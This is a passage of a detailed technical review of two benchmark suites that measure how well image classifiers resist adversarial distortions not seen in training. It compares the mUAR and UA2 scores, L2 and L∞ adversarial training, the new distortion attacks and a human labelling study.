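Much of the decline in the mUAR could come from one Lp attack, L1. L1 attacks are even more concentrated than L2 attacks, and Kang and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that accuracy against them falls when L∞ training gets heavy. If the UAR against L1 fell by as much as the UAR against L2 (31.7 points between the limits of 4 and 32), that would lower the mUAR by 5.3 points, half of the total decline. The mUAR doesn't show how the rest of the decline divides among warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise. So the claim that these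 networks overfit to L∞ is well supported, but the evidence is strongest for attacks closely related to L∞.

### What L2 training helps with, and fog

L2 training gave the highest mUAR of any single-attack training the suite allows, and Kang and colleagues present it as the baseline for later defences to beat. They found it helps against every attack except fog.

L2 training helps with most of the distortions, which isn't surprising because L1, JPEG, Gabor noise and small elastic warps all somewhat resemble L2 attacks. The L2-trained networks also resist L∞ attacks well. The network trained with an L2 limit of 2,400 has a UAR of 79.6 against L∞, while the L∞-trained network with the best L∞ score has only 60.0 against L2. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar asymmetry between L1 and L∞ training on CIFAR-10.

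Fog was already an exception in 2019, when adversarially trained networks did badly even on random fog, brightness and contrast changes. Kang and colleagues call this especially surprising for brightness and contrast, which have one adjustable number each, and note that earlier work on CIFAR-10 had found the same for fog and contrast.

One possible reason is that Lp training teaches a network to disregard faint detail because an attacker can easily change it. The network then depends more on strong, broad differences between light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken. This would explain why the damage appears even without an attacker, and would mean that heavier Lp training can't fix the problem and may make it worse. Because fog counts for only a sixth of the mUAR, an average of 50.7 can hide the problem.

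### Training on two attacks at once

To address any gaps left by training on one attack, Kang and colleagues tried training on two, using the same "max" strategy as in 2019.

The best network trained on both L∞ and L2 attacks had an mUAR of 50.9, compared with 50.7 for the best network trained on L2 alone. Joint training takes about twice the computation, and the 0.2-point gain is too small to distinguish from the effect of a different random seed. In the August 2019 version of the experiment, adding L∞ to L2 training slightly improved robustness to L1 attacks and did not reduce robustness to the others.

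That L∞ adds so little makes sense given the first table. Networks trained on L2 attacks already have a UAR of about 80 against L∞, so the second attack rarely shows them anything new. A more useful partner would be an attack that L2 or L∞ training doesn't cover, but those pairs were the ones that went wrong. Training on L∞ and L1 together gave worse results than training on either one alone, except at small L1 sizes. Training on L∞ and elastic attacks together also did badly. (Neither pair would qualify for an mUAR under the suite's rule, so the experiment only tests whether broader training is feasible at all.)

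The problem was overfitting to the training images, as in 2019. Kang and colleagues tracked one joint run with L∞ and elastic limits of 4. Accuracy against elastic attacks kept rising on the training images, but on the validation images it peaked and then fell considerably. In their single-attack runs, validation accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Stopping joint training when validation accuracy peaked might therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy, although it wouldn't have made the two attacks any easier to learn together.

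Their general explanation is that harder training tasks, with more varied distortions or larger limits, make overfitting more likely. If so, adding each remaining distortion to training would make the problem worse. More training images or larger networks could change that, although ResNet-101 had helped only a little. These results show that joint training failed with ResNet-50 networks on the images of 100 classes, but not that it can't work.

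### Networks without adversarial training

Kang and colleagues also tested networks that had never seen an attack during training. Two results stand out.

AugMix varies the training images by putting copies of each one through random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels, and blending them with the original. The network learns to give similar answers for the different versions. A network trained with AugMix had an mUAR of 23.2, compared with 13.2 for its baseline.

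The other network was a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, which had trained on about a billion images. Its mUAR was 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design without the extra images. This improvement was a little over half of AugMix's, and it took nearly 800 times as many images as the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set.

Both scores are well below those of the Lp-trained networks. Even the lightest L2 training, with a limit of 150, gives an mUAR of 27.1 and reduces clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. An mUAR of 23.2 corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 15% over the six attacks and their sizes, which is too low to be much use to anyone who expects attacks.

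AugMix avoids the attack steps that make adversarial training slow, and methods like it have no particular attack to overfit to. Kang and colleagues suggest them as a direction for research. Testing AugMix and L2 training separately can't show whether their benefits would add up if the two were combined.

### How much robustness carries over

Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Whether "little" is fair depends on what that robustness is compared with.

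Lp training raises the mUAR from 14.0 for an undefended network to 42.3 with the best L∞ training and 50.7 with the best L2 training. These scores correspond to accuracies of roughly 9%, 28% and 34%, averaged over the six attacks and their six sizes. The networks had not trained on any of these attacks. Someone deploying a classifier without knowing which attacks to expect would be much better off with the L2-trained network than with an undefended one, provided that a clean accuracy of 77% instead of 87% is acceptable.

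The Lp-trained networks look worse when compared with the specialists, whose average accuracy is about 66%. The best L2-trained network closes about 43% of the distance between the ordinary network and a score of 100, and the best L∞-trained network closes about a third. Kang and colleagues show that robustness to the training attack greatly overstates robustness to other attacks. For example, one network with a UAR of 89 against L∞ attacks has an mUAR of 37.5.

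One of the paper's figures makes the gap look as wide as possible by showing, for each training attack, only the network trained with the largest limit. For L∞ that limit is 32, and the network's mUAR is more than 10 points below that of the network trained with a limit of 4. A reader who sees only that figure would underestimate how well L∞ training can do when the limit is chosen with other attacks in mind.

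However, the mUAR may overstate the networks' robustness, because the smallest attack sizes count for so much. Suppose a network equalled the specialists at the three smallest sizes of every attack and got every image wrong at the three largest. Its mUAR would be about 62, higher than any Lp-trained network's in the experiment. The Lp-trained networks could therefore have these scores even if they resist weak versions of the held-out attacks and fail under strong ones. The one case that Kang and colleagues plotted in detail fits this pattern, since the L2-trained network withstood small elastic warps but not large ones.

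Lp-trained models partially resist most new distortions, though they probably resist the weak versions much better than the strong ones. Their training hardly helps against fog, and beyond a certain training limit, more L∞ training makes them worse. An attacker who is free to choose the distortion would therefore use strong fog.

A developer also can't use the results to predict how a model will handle a seventh attack. The suite measures how well robustness carries over to six distortions, and the explanations for the pattern (diffuse and concentrated changes, or the loss of faint detail) came after the measurements. Four years later, *Position* (2024) still described little understanding of which other attacks a defence will resist if it can resist a given one.

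## The 2023 suite: nineteen distortions and a simpler score

On 30 October 2023, Kang and colleagues posted a fourth version of their paper, with the same aim but new attacks, more images and a different score. Maximilian Kaufmann, then at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, is the first of its eleven authors. Four of the others worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that hosts the code under the name *adversarial-corruptions*.

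By then, several researchers had built defences against attacks not seen in training. Kang and colleagues argue that these defences were hard to compare without a standard benchmark, and that the available attacks were too few and too similar to test them properly. Related work on resisting several attacks at once mostly combined Lp limits and let developers train on the attacks used in the test. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues add that classifiers used for safety, such as those that screen for biological threats, might one day face AI systems that invent new ways to evade them.

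The researchers present ImageNet-UA as a new benchmark and do not discuss the 2020 suite, so their reasons for abandoning its scoring method can only be inferred. They count eighteen of the nineteen attacks as new, all except Elastic. However, the team had already released four of the eighteen (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) in 2019, so fourteen are new to this version.

CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists the paper under another title, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023), and says it was published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in September 2023. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn for a meeting the following spring, so the record may reflect a submission rather than an acceptance. There seem to be no public reviews or acceptance decision, so it is safest to treat the paper as a preprint.

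### An average over attackers

The 2020 suite had a score but no formal definition of the thing it measured. The 2023 version has one. Let *S* with the subscript *x* and superscript *A* stand for all the images that attack *A* can make from the photograph *x* within its limit. The unforeseen robustness of a classifier *f* is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ A\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[\min_{x_{\text{adv}}\in S_x^{A}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_{\text{adv}})=y\}\right]$$

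The inner minimum is 1 if the classifier gives the correct label *y* to every image in the set, and 0 if it mislabels even one. The average runs over photographs drawn from 𝒟 and attackers drawn from 𝒜.

Suppose there are four photographs and two equally common attackers, one who warps images and one who adds snow. If the classifier withstands the warps on three photographs and the snow on one, its unforeseen robustness is ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼, or 50%. If one attacker could choose between warping and snow for each photograph, the classifier would get at most one of the four right, or 25%. The definition suits a setting with many attackers who each use one method. A single attacker who looked for the model's weakest point would push accuracy below this average.

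As in the earlier versions, every attack is a differentiable program *A*(*x*, δ), and PGD searches for the worst parameters δ within an L∞ or L2 limit. Any wrong label now counts as a success, whereas the 2020 attacks aimed for a particular one. (The formula printed for this search has the attacker minimise the loss on the correct label, which would help the classifier. This is presumably a slip.)

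### UA2 and its three levels

To turn the definition into a number, Kang and colleagues chose eight core attacks and gave them equal weight. Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is the plain average of a model's accuracies against them:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here Acc(*A*, ε_A, *f*) is the percentage of test images that *f* still labels correctly under attack *A* at size ε_A. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high size, which gives three scores. The paper's comparisons use the medium size, and "UA2" with no size given means the medium score.

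| Core attack | Norm | ImageNet sizes (low, medium, high) | CIFAR-10 sizes (low, medium, high) | Steps (ImageNet, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L∞ | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 80, 50 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 100, 30 |
| Wood | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 80, 70 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 90, 60 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 90, 30 |
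| Pixel | L2 | 3, 5, 10 | 1, 5, 10 | 100, 60 |
| Snow | L2 | 10, 15, 25 | 3, 4, 5 | 100, 20 |
| Gabor | L∞ | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 100, 80 |

Scoring a model on ImageNet at one level takes eight runs and 740 optimisation steps per image. The 2020 suite needed 36 runs of 200 steps, or 7,200 steps per image. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, ten times as many as ImageNet-100's, so the total is 37 million steps, compared with 36 million for the 2020 suite. Using fewer distortion sizes and steps therefore offset the move from 100 classes to 1,000. Kang and colleagues timed the attacks on a ResNet-50 and found that most were not much slower than an ordinary PGD attack.

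CIFAR-10-UA gained more from the rebuild than ImageNet-UA. It used to cover only half of the 2020 suite's attacks, but now has all eight core attacks. It takes 400 steps per image, so trying out a new defence on it requires less compute. Its attacks get fewer steps, only 20 for Snow, so some may fall further short of the worst case.

### Rules for the developer

The attacker has white-box access, and developers must let the attacker compute gradients, because defences that only hide their gradients have repeatedly failed. Developers must also not use the attacks in the test distribution at all. This is stricter than the 2020 rule, which covered only training, because it also forbids choosing a network by its UA2, which depends on the core attacks.

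The other eleven attacks are set aside for developers to tune their defences on. This is a clear improvement on 2020, when the only attacks left for tuning closely resembled those used in training.

### Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel

Wood draws rings like those of a sawn log over the photograph. The pattern comes from one formula:

$$F(x,y)=\sin\left(\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right)$$

Here *x* and *y* are coordinates measured from the centre of the rings. The square root is the distance from the centre, and its sine rises and falls as the distance grows, repeating every 2π (about 6.28) units. At (3, 4), the distance is 5 and the sine is −0.96, so the point is near the middle of a dark ring.

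The attacker changes the coordinates that go into the formula at each point. If the inputs change from (3, 4) to (3.6, 4.8), the distance becomes 6 and the value rises to −0.28, a mid-grey. With inputs of (4.8, 6.4), the distance is 8, the value is 0.99 and the dark spot turns bright. The attacker uses the slope of the sine curve to choose the direction of the change. At a distance of 5, for example, a small push outwards makes the point lighter. The permitted changes are much smaller than these, 0.05 at the medium level, so the rings bend without losing their shape. How far they bend depends on how many pixels make up one unit, which the formula doesn't specify.

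Glitch imitates a corrupted image file. The program first greys out the picture and cuts it into horizontal bars. It then shifts the colour channels sideways within each bar, independently of one another, by amounts the attacker optimises. If a bar contains a white spot on a dark background, and the red channel moves three pixels to the right while green and blue stay in place, the spot gets a red fringe on its right and a blue-green one on its left. Shapes also break at the boundaries between bars, since each bar has its own shifts. The greying happens whatever the attacker does, so part of the damage does not depend on the optimisation.

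Kaleidoscope scatters randomly coloured polygons over the photograph. The attacker then adjusts the colour of each polygon's interior, which must stay uniform, and the lightness of each pixel along its border. To decide whether a 400-pixel interior should become redder, the attacker adds up the gradients of all 400 pixels. The border pixels allow much finer control, similar to an Lp attack on a thin line. The limit applies only to these adjustments, so it doesn't count the parts of the photograph that the polygons already cover. At the medium level of 0.1, a colour value can move by about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale.

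Pixel makes parts of the photograph look low-resolution. It divides the image into square blocks and computes the average colour of each one, and the attacker chooses how far each block moves towards its average. For example, if a block has four pixels with values 40, 80, 120 and 160, their average is 100. At a level of 0 they keep their values, at 0.5 they become 70, 90, 110 and 130, and at 1 all four become 100. The attack limits the L2 norm of the levels, so if levels run from 0 to 1, a limit of 5 allows the attacker to average 25 blocks completely or 100 blocks halfway. Most of the other attacks add something to the picture, but Pixel can only remove detail, so the attacker has to fool the classifier by choosing which detail to remove.

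### Changes to the four older attacks

JPEG, Snow, Gabor and Elastic work on the same principles as in 2020, but they use new distortion sizes and fewer steps, and any wrong label now counts as a success. Scores against the 2020 and 2023 versions of these attacks therefore can't be compared.

JPEG still has an L∞ limit on the compressed coefficients, now written in units of 1/255. Gabor still optimises the entries of a sparse grid, but its limit has gone from hundreds to hundredths, which only makes sense if the scale has changed. Snow now has an L2 limit on the intensities of its flakes, which lets the attacker concentrate on a few of them. A limit of 15 allows 225 flakes of intensity 1 or 25 of intensity 3. Kang and colleagues no longer mention the direction in which the flakes fall.

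Elastic keeps its Gaussian smoothing, but its limit has changed from an L∞ limit of 0.25 to 16 to an L2 limit of 0.1 to 0.5 on the whole displacement field. The unit has almost certainly changed too. If it were still one pixel, the medium attack would move nothing by more than a quarter of a pixel, and specialists could resist warps of that size almost without loss in 2020. But the medium attack cuts the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 76.1% to 23.8%.

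### The eleven extra attacks

Nine of the extra attacks need only a line each.

| Extra attack | What it does to the photograph | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Mixes it with a blurred copy | The mixture at each pixel, smoothed across neighbours |
| Edge | Finds the outlines of objects | Ordinary pixel changes, on the outlines only |
| FBM (fractional Brownian motion) | Overlays layers of smooth random noise, from coarse to fine | The vectors that generate the noise |
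| HSV | Converts colours to hue, saturation and value | Changes to those three numbers |
| Klotski | Cuts it into blocks, like a sliding-block puzzle | The shift of each block |
| Mix | Blends it with a picture from another class | The blend at each pixel, smoothed across neighbours |
| Polkadot | Adds randomly coloured circles | The size of each circle |
| Prison | Puts grey bars across it | The pixels inside the bars |
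| Whirlpool | Twists it in several places | The strength of each twist |

Texture fades the surface pattern of an object and leaves its outline. The program first runs a Canny edge detector, a standard method from 1986 that marks the pixels where brightness changes abruptly. The program then paints those pixels black and whitens the rest, so a photograph of an elephant looks something like a line drawing, with the wrinkled skin faded. Each pixel away from the edges has its own whitening level. A level of 0.4 moves a value of 100 two fifths of the way to 255, to 162.

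The attacker controls only the whitening levels. An edge detector's yes-or-no decisions have no useful gradient, but this doesn't hinder the search because the program detects edges in the original photograph and keeps them fixed. The attacker can whiten some places less than others, leaving only the texture that suggests a wrong class. The method separates shape from texture only roughly. A zebra's stripes, for example, are sharp changes in brightness, so an edge detector will treat their borders as outlines and preserve much of the texture.

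Fog counted toward the 2020 score but is now an extra. Kang and colleagues say they picked the core attacks for diversity and for effectiveness across networks of different sizes, but they don't explain why they moved fog. One argument for the move is that it leaves only two of the three closely correlated attacks (fog, snow and Gabor noise) in the average. But fog was also the one distortion against which L2 training had not helped, and a developer whose model does very badly on fog can now report a UA2 that doesn't reflect it.

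Several extras are similar to core attacks. Klotski and Whirlpool move the contents of the picture, as Elastic does; Blur removes detail, much as Pixel does; and Polkadot resembles Kaleidoscope. The extras are therefore useful for tuning, since a defence that does well on them will probably do well on the core set. But the core attacks are less unforeseen for a developer who has tuned on the extras. The rule bars developers only from using the test attacks, so even training on Whirlpool seems to be allowed.

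### The two suites compared

| | 2020 suite | 2023 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet-100; CIFAR-10 for three of the six attacks | All 1,000 ImageNet classes; CIFAR-10 for every attack |
| Attacks in the score | L1, JPEG, Elastic, Fog, Snow, Gabor | JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow, Gabor |
| Attacks for tuning | None set aside | Eleven extras |
| Attacker's goal | A particular wrong label | Any wrong label |
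| Sizes | Six per attack, all in one score | Three per attack, one score for each level |
| Choice of sizes | Matched to L∞ through specialist networks | Fixed list, with a human study of the medium level |
| Score | mUAR, accuracy relative to specialists | UA2, plain average accuracy |
| Rule for developers | No adversarial training on the six attacks | No use of the eight attacks, and gradients must be available |

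### Testing the attacks

To check that using gradients was worthwhile, Kang and colleagues also tried a randomised grid search that made 1,000 predictions per image. It reduced average accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for the gradient attacks. The gradient attacks also needed much less computation, since they take at most 100 steps, each with one prediction and one gradient computation.

The paper does not name the network in this comparison, but it can't have been an ordinary ResNet-50, since a single random draw of each attack brings that network down to about 55%. The paper also reports only the average over the attacks. Random search is hopeless for thousands of parameters, but Glitch, with a few shifts per bar, may have few enough for random search to compete with the gradient attack, as grid search did on rotations. The test shows that the gradient attacks are much better than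 random search on average, but not how close each one gets to the worst case.

Another appendix, on whether attacks transfer between networks, gives figures for individual attacks on a ResNet-50. In this experiment, the network had a clean accuracy of 75.2% on 1,000 images.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Accuracy with random parameters (%) | Accuracy after optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 |
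| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 30.8 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 30.4 |
| Average | 56.4 | 13.2 |

The optimised average is well above the 1.6% that the same type of network gets in the main results, so the settings here were probably weaker, but the pattern is still informative. Random snow and random JPEG changes are almost harmless until the attacker optimises them. Kaleidoscope's random polygons, however, cut the network's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3% on their own, leaving little for optimisation to reduce. For this network, Kaleidoscope measures sensitivity to clutter rather than resistance to an adversary. Newer networks cope better with random polygons. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, kept 47.7% accuracy against them and fell to 4.7% only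 after optimisation.

The same appendix shows that part of the damage does carry over from one model to another. The vision transformer averaged 60.0% on images optimised against ResNet-50, compared with 69.2% on random versions and 6.5% on images optimised against the transformer itself.

Every attack starts from random parameters, so a score could vary from run to run. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 points for an L2-trained one. These figures measure only the randomness in the attack. Scores may differ more between two networks trained in the same way from different starting points.

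Another reason to be careful with the high level is that the Elastic attack on ImageNet may run out of steps before it reaches the worst permitted parameters. It takes 100 steps with a step size of 0.003. If the step size is the L2 length of each step, the parameters can move at most 0.3 in total, but two permitted sets of parameters can be as much as 1 apart at the high level. Kang and colleagues chose the step sizes after extensive trials, but each attack has only one step size for all three levels.

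### Can people still recognise the images?

In 2020 the researchers judged by eye whether an attacked image still showed its object. For the 2023 suite, they paid people on an online platform 5 cents per label. Four people labeled each image, either choosing a class from a list or marking the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer was used. The researchers told raters to avoid the "corrupted" option unless they needed it.

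| Images | Labelled correctly (%) | Marked corrupted or ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4 | 4.2 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 |

Seven of the eight attacks lower human accuracy by 2 to 5.4 points, far less than they lower classifier accuracy. The exception is Glitch, where raters marked about one image in six as too corrupted. By Kang and colleagues' definition, misclassifying such an image is not an error. Because Glitch makes up an eighth of UA2, these images slightly lower the highest score a model with human-like vision could reach, but no classifier is close enough to that limit for this to matter yet.

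The researchers report an average of 91.2% for the attacked images, a drop of 4.2 points from unaltered ones. The eight attack rows average 90.8%, a drop of 4.6 points, but this discrepancy makes no substantive difference.

Several details limit the study's precision. Raters marked unaltered photographs as corrupted or ambiguous more often than images under the JPEG, Elastic, Pixel or Wood attacks, so they probably also chose that option for photographs with several objects or confusing labels. The number of classes is given as 200 in one place and 100 in another. Raters also chose from a short list that was certain to contain the right answer, while an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels. Kang and colleagues do not say which network the attacks were optimised against, although attacks on a robust network damage an image more visibly than attacks on an ordinary one. The study covers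 only the medium level on ImageNet photographs, and nobody ran the same check for the high level or for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, where objects have much less detail to lose to pixelation or warping.

### What the simpler score gives up

The mUAR compared a model with specialist models trained on each attack. UA2 has no such comparison, so a score of 20% may mean that the model generalises badly, or that the attacks are so hard that even a specialist would do little better. Kang and colleagues introduce the benchmark by saying that defences must overcome a "generalization gap", but UA2 doesn't measure that gap because it leaves out the accuracy the model could have had if its developer had known the attack.

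The likely reason for the simpler score is the computing time the old one required. In 2019 the team estimated that adversarially training one network on ImageNet-100 took at least 192 processor-hours. Full ImageNet has about ten times as many training images, so at the same speed per image, training six specialists for each of eight attacks would take around 92,000 processor-hours. A new attack or a better training method would mean starting again. Plain accuracy also avoids the doubts about the ResNet-50 specialists, and readers can understand it without a table of reference values.

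In the human study, people label about 91% of the attacked images correctly, which shows that the images can be recognised and that a perfect classifier would score far above today's. Unlike the specialists' results, the study doesn't measure how much of that gap a developer could close with present methods.

Without calibration, some attacks also affect the average more than others. Among the ten networks in Kang and colleagues' table, accuracy ranges from 0% to 52.6% against JPEG and from 0.3% to 17.2% against Pixel. Each attack counts for an eighth of UA2, but the range for JPEG is about three times as wide, so JPEG does more to separate the models. The 2020 suite used sizes chosen to make the attacks roughly equally hard for a specialist. The researchers list the 2023 sizes but give no rule for choosing them, and "low", "medium" and "high" may mean quite different degrees of difficulty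 from one attack to the next.

The loss of the six-size range is the more serious of the two, because a table of medium scores shows each defence's performance at only one size, which the team had warned against in 2019. The suite also has low and high levels, and the appendix has charts for all three, so a developer can report three scores and show whether a ranking holds. Separate levels also have an advantage over mUAR, in which good results at small sizes could hide a collapse at large ones.

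A developer can recover part of the missing comparison with little extra work by reporting clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack alongside UA2. Working out how much of a low score comes from the attacks being unfamiliar still requires training specialist models on the core attacks, and none have been published for the 2023 suite.

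## How Lp-trained and ordinary models scored on the 2023 suite

Every network scores low on the rebuilt suite. People in the human study labelled about 91% of the attacked images correctly, but the best network that Kang and colleagues list has a UA2 of 27.7, and an ordinary ResNet-50 has 1.6. Some networks score higher because of adversarial training on Lp attacks, others because of newer designs and better ordinary training.

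### Lp training on ResNet-50

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on full ImageNet with several L∞ and L2 limits. These limits are on the 0 to 1 scale, so an L2 limit of 5 equals 1,275 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the 1,200 used for one network in the 2020 experiment.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| L∞, ε = 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
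| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| L2, ε = 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, ε = 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| L2, ε = 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

The L2-trained network with ε = 5 scores 12.3 points higher than the ordinary network on UA2 but 20 points lower on clean accuracy. The L∞-trained network with ε = 8/255 scores 8.4 points higher on UA2 and 21.6 points lower on clean accuracy. If attackers use the eight core attacks equally often at the medium size, the L2-trained network labels more images correctly than the ordinary one only when they alter more than 62% of images. For the L∞-trained network, the threshold is 72%.

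The rows for L∞ at 2/255 and L2 at 1 are identical, probably because of a copying error. At larger limits, L2 training is clearly better. L2 training at ε = 3 has about the same clean accuracy as L∞ training at 4/255, but its UA2 is 4.3 points higher.

In the 2020 results, raising the L∞ training limit stopped helping somewhere between 4 and 8, and raising it further hurt. The 2023 scores are still rising at 8/255, the largest limit in the series, so they don't show whether the same decline happens on full ImageNet.

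### Which attacks Lp training helps against

The next table gives accuracy against each core attack for three ResNet-50 networks and three larger ones. The L∞ row shows accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255, which doesn't count toward UA2.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L∞ (8/255) | ResNet-50, L2 (5) | ViT-base, L∞ (4/255) | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary |
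|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| L∞ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
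| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

On ResNet-50, Lp training helps most against JPEG, Wood, Snow and Glitch. It adds about 7 points against Elastic and almost nothing against Gabor and Kaleidoscope.

Kaleidoscope mostly tests whether a network can recognize objects despite clutter, which Lp training doesn't teach. A small L∞-trained Swin network (a transformer that processes the image in windows) labels 71.1% of clean images correctly but only 10.2% under Kaleidoscope's random polygons. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small modern convolutional network without adversarial training, labels 60.7% correctly under the polygons.

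On ResNet-50, the L2-trained network's advantage over the L∞-trained network comes entirely from the JPEG attack, which resembles an Lp attack. The L2-trained network has 39.7% accuracy against JPEG, and the L∞-trained network has 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network is slightly ahead, with 10.4% to the L2-trained network's 10.2%. The case for L2 training as the stronger baseline on ImageNet therefore depends on the JPEG result.

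The 6.9% is also odd, because two larger networks with L∞ training at 4/255, ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base, score 52.6% and 39.0% against the same JPEG attack. ResNet-50 may differ from them in some relevant way, or something may have gone wrong in that run. If ResNet-50 had scored 30%, its UA2 would have been 12.9 and the L2 lead only one point.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that a network trained on Wood alone had 93.0% accuracy against Wood, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its average over the twelve attacks in the test was 19.4%. These results suggest that Wood is easy to resist for a network that has trained on it, but the figures don't carry over directly to ImageNet because the clean accuracy suggests an easier classification task.

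### Does the L2 advantage hold elsewhere?

On CIFAR-10, L2 training with ε = 1 gives a UA2 of 45.8, compared with 41.5 for L∞ training at 8/255. The L2-trained network has lower clean accuracy, 82.3% against 86.1%. Kang and colleagues report two other CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same L∞ limit, which score 39.8 and 41.4 on UA2. The 4.3-point lead is larger than the differences among the three L∞-trained networks, though not by a wide margin.

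L2 training loses its lead over L∞ training when the networks train on 50 million images from a diffusion model, a thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. UA2 rises by about 5 points to 51.2 with L2 training and by about 10 points to 51.5 with L∞ training. Clean accuracies are 95.2% and 92.4%, respectively. The training limits were also half as large (0.5 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞), so the extra images may not be the only cause.

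L2 training has a larger lead on ImageNet-100, where an L2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 25.0 and an L∞-trained one has 17.5. However, the L2 limit was very large (4,800/255, or about 18.8), and the L2-trained network's clean accuracy is 8 points lower. The paper's main text gives the best Lp score in this comparison as 22.6, which conflicts with the 25.0 in its appendix.

Another CIFAR-10 figure looks wrong. An appendix lists an L2-trained network with ε = 2 that has a UA2 of only 21.4 and a clean accuracy of 95.5%, close to an ordinary network's 95.8%. Training with ε = 1 had already lowered clean accuracy to 82.3%, so a network trained with ε = 2 should be much less accurate than an ordinary one. Perhaps the label is wrong, or the training was much weaker than labeled. The main text uses this 21.4 as the best Lp baseline, although the same appendix table lists an L∞-trained network with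 a UA2 of 39.8.

L2 training is a sensible baseline to report, but these results don't establish that it handles unforeseen distortions better than L∞ training in general. The size of its lead depends on the images, the training limits and the amount of data, and on ImageNet it also depends on a single attack.

### High scores without adversarial training

ConvNeXt-V2-large was not trained on L∞ attacks and, as expected, has 0.0% accuracy against them. Its clean accuracy is 87.3%, and its UA2 is 19.2, higher than that of either Lp-trained ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness is not necessary for unforeseen robustness, although they find that the two are correlated among adversarially trained networks.

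Part of the difference comes from comparing a 2023 network with a 2015 design. ConvNeXt-base, with 89 million parameters, allows a comparison within one design. With ordinary training it has a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a UA2 of 9.7. With L∞ training at 4/255 (one table in the paper gives 8/255), it has 76.1% and 22.3. Adversarial training therefore raises UA2 by 12.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points, whereas on ResNet-50 the same limit raises UA2 by 6.3 and lowers clean accuracy by 12.2. Adversarial training would break even on that ResNet-50 with about 66% of images under attack, compared with 38% on ConvNeXt-base. Lp training has a much better trade-off on the modern design, and the L∞-trained ViT-base has a still higher UA2 of 25.8.

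The two approaches protect against different attacks. The L∞-trained ViT-base beats ConvNeXt-V2-large by more than 50 points on JPEG and by 23 on Snow, while ConvNeXt-V2-large does better on Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor. An attacker who knew that ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0% against JPEG would use JPEG. On a measure that counts only the most damaging attack, ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0 and the L∞-trained ViT-base 8.1.

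### Size, pretraining and augmentation

Unlike its predecessor, ConvNeXt-V2 first trains without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and it has a new normalisation layer, which rescales signals inside the network. Kang and colleagues compared the two versions at equal sizes.

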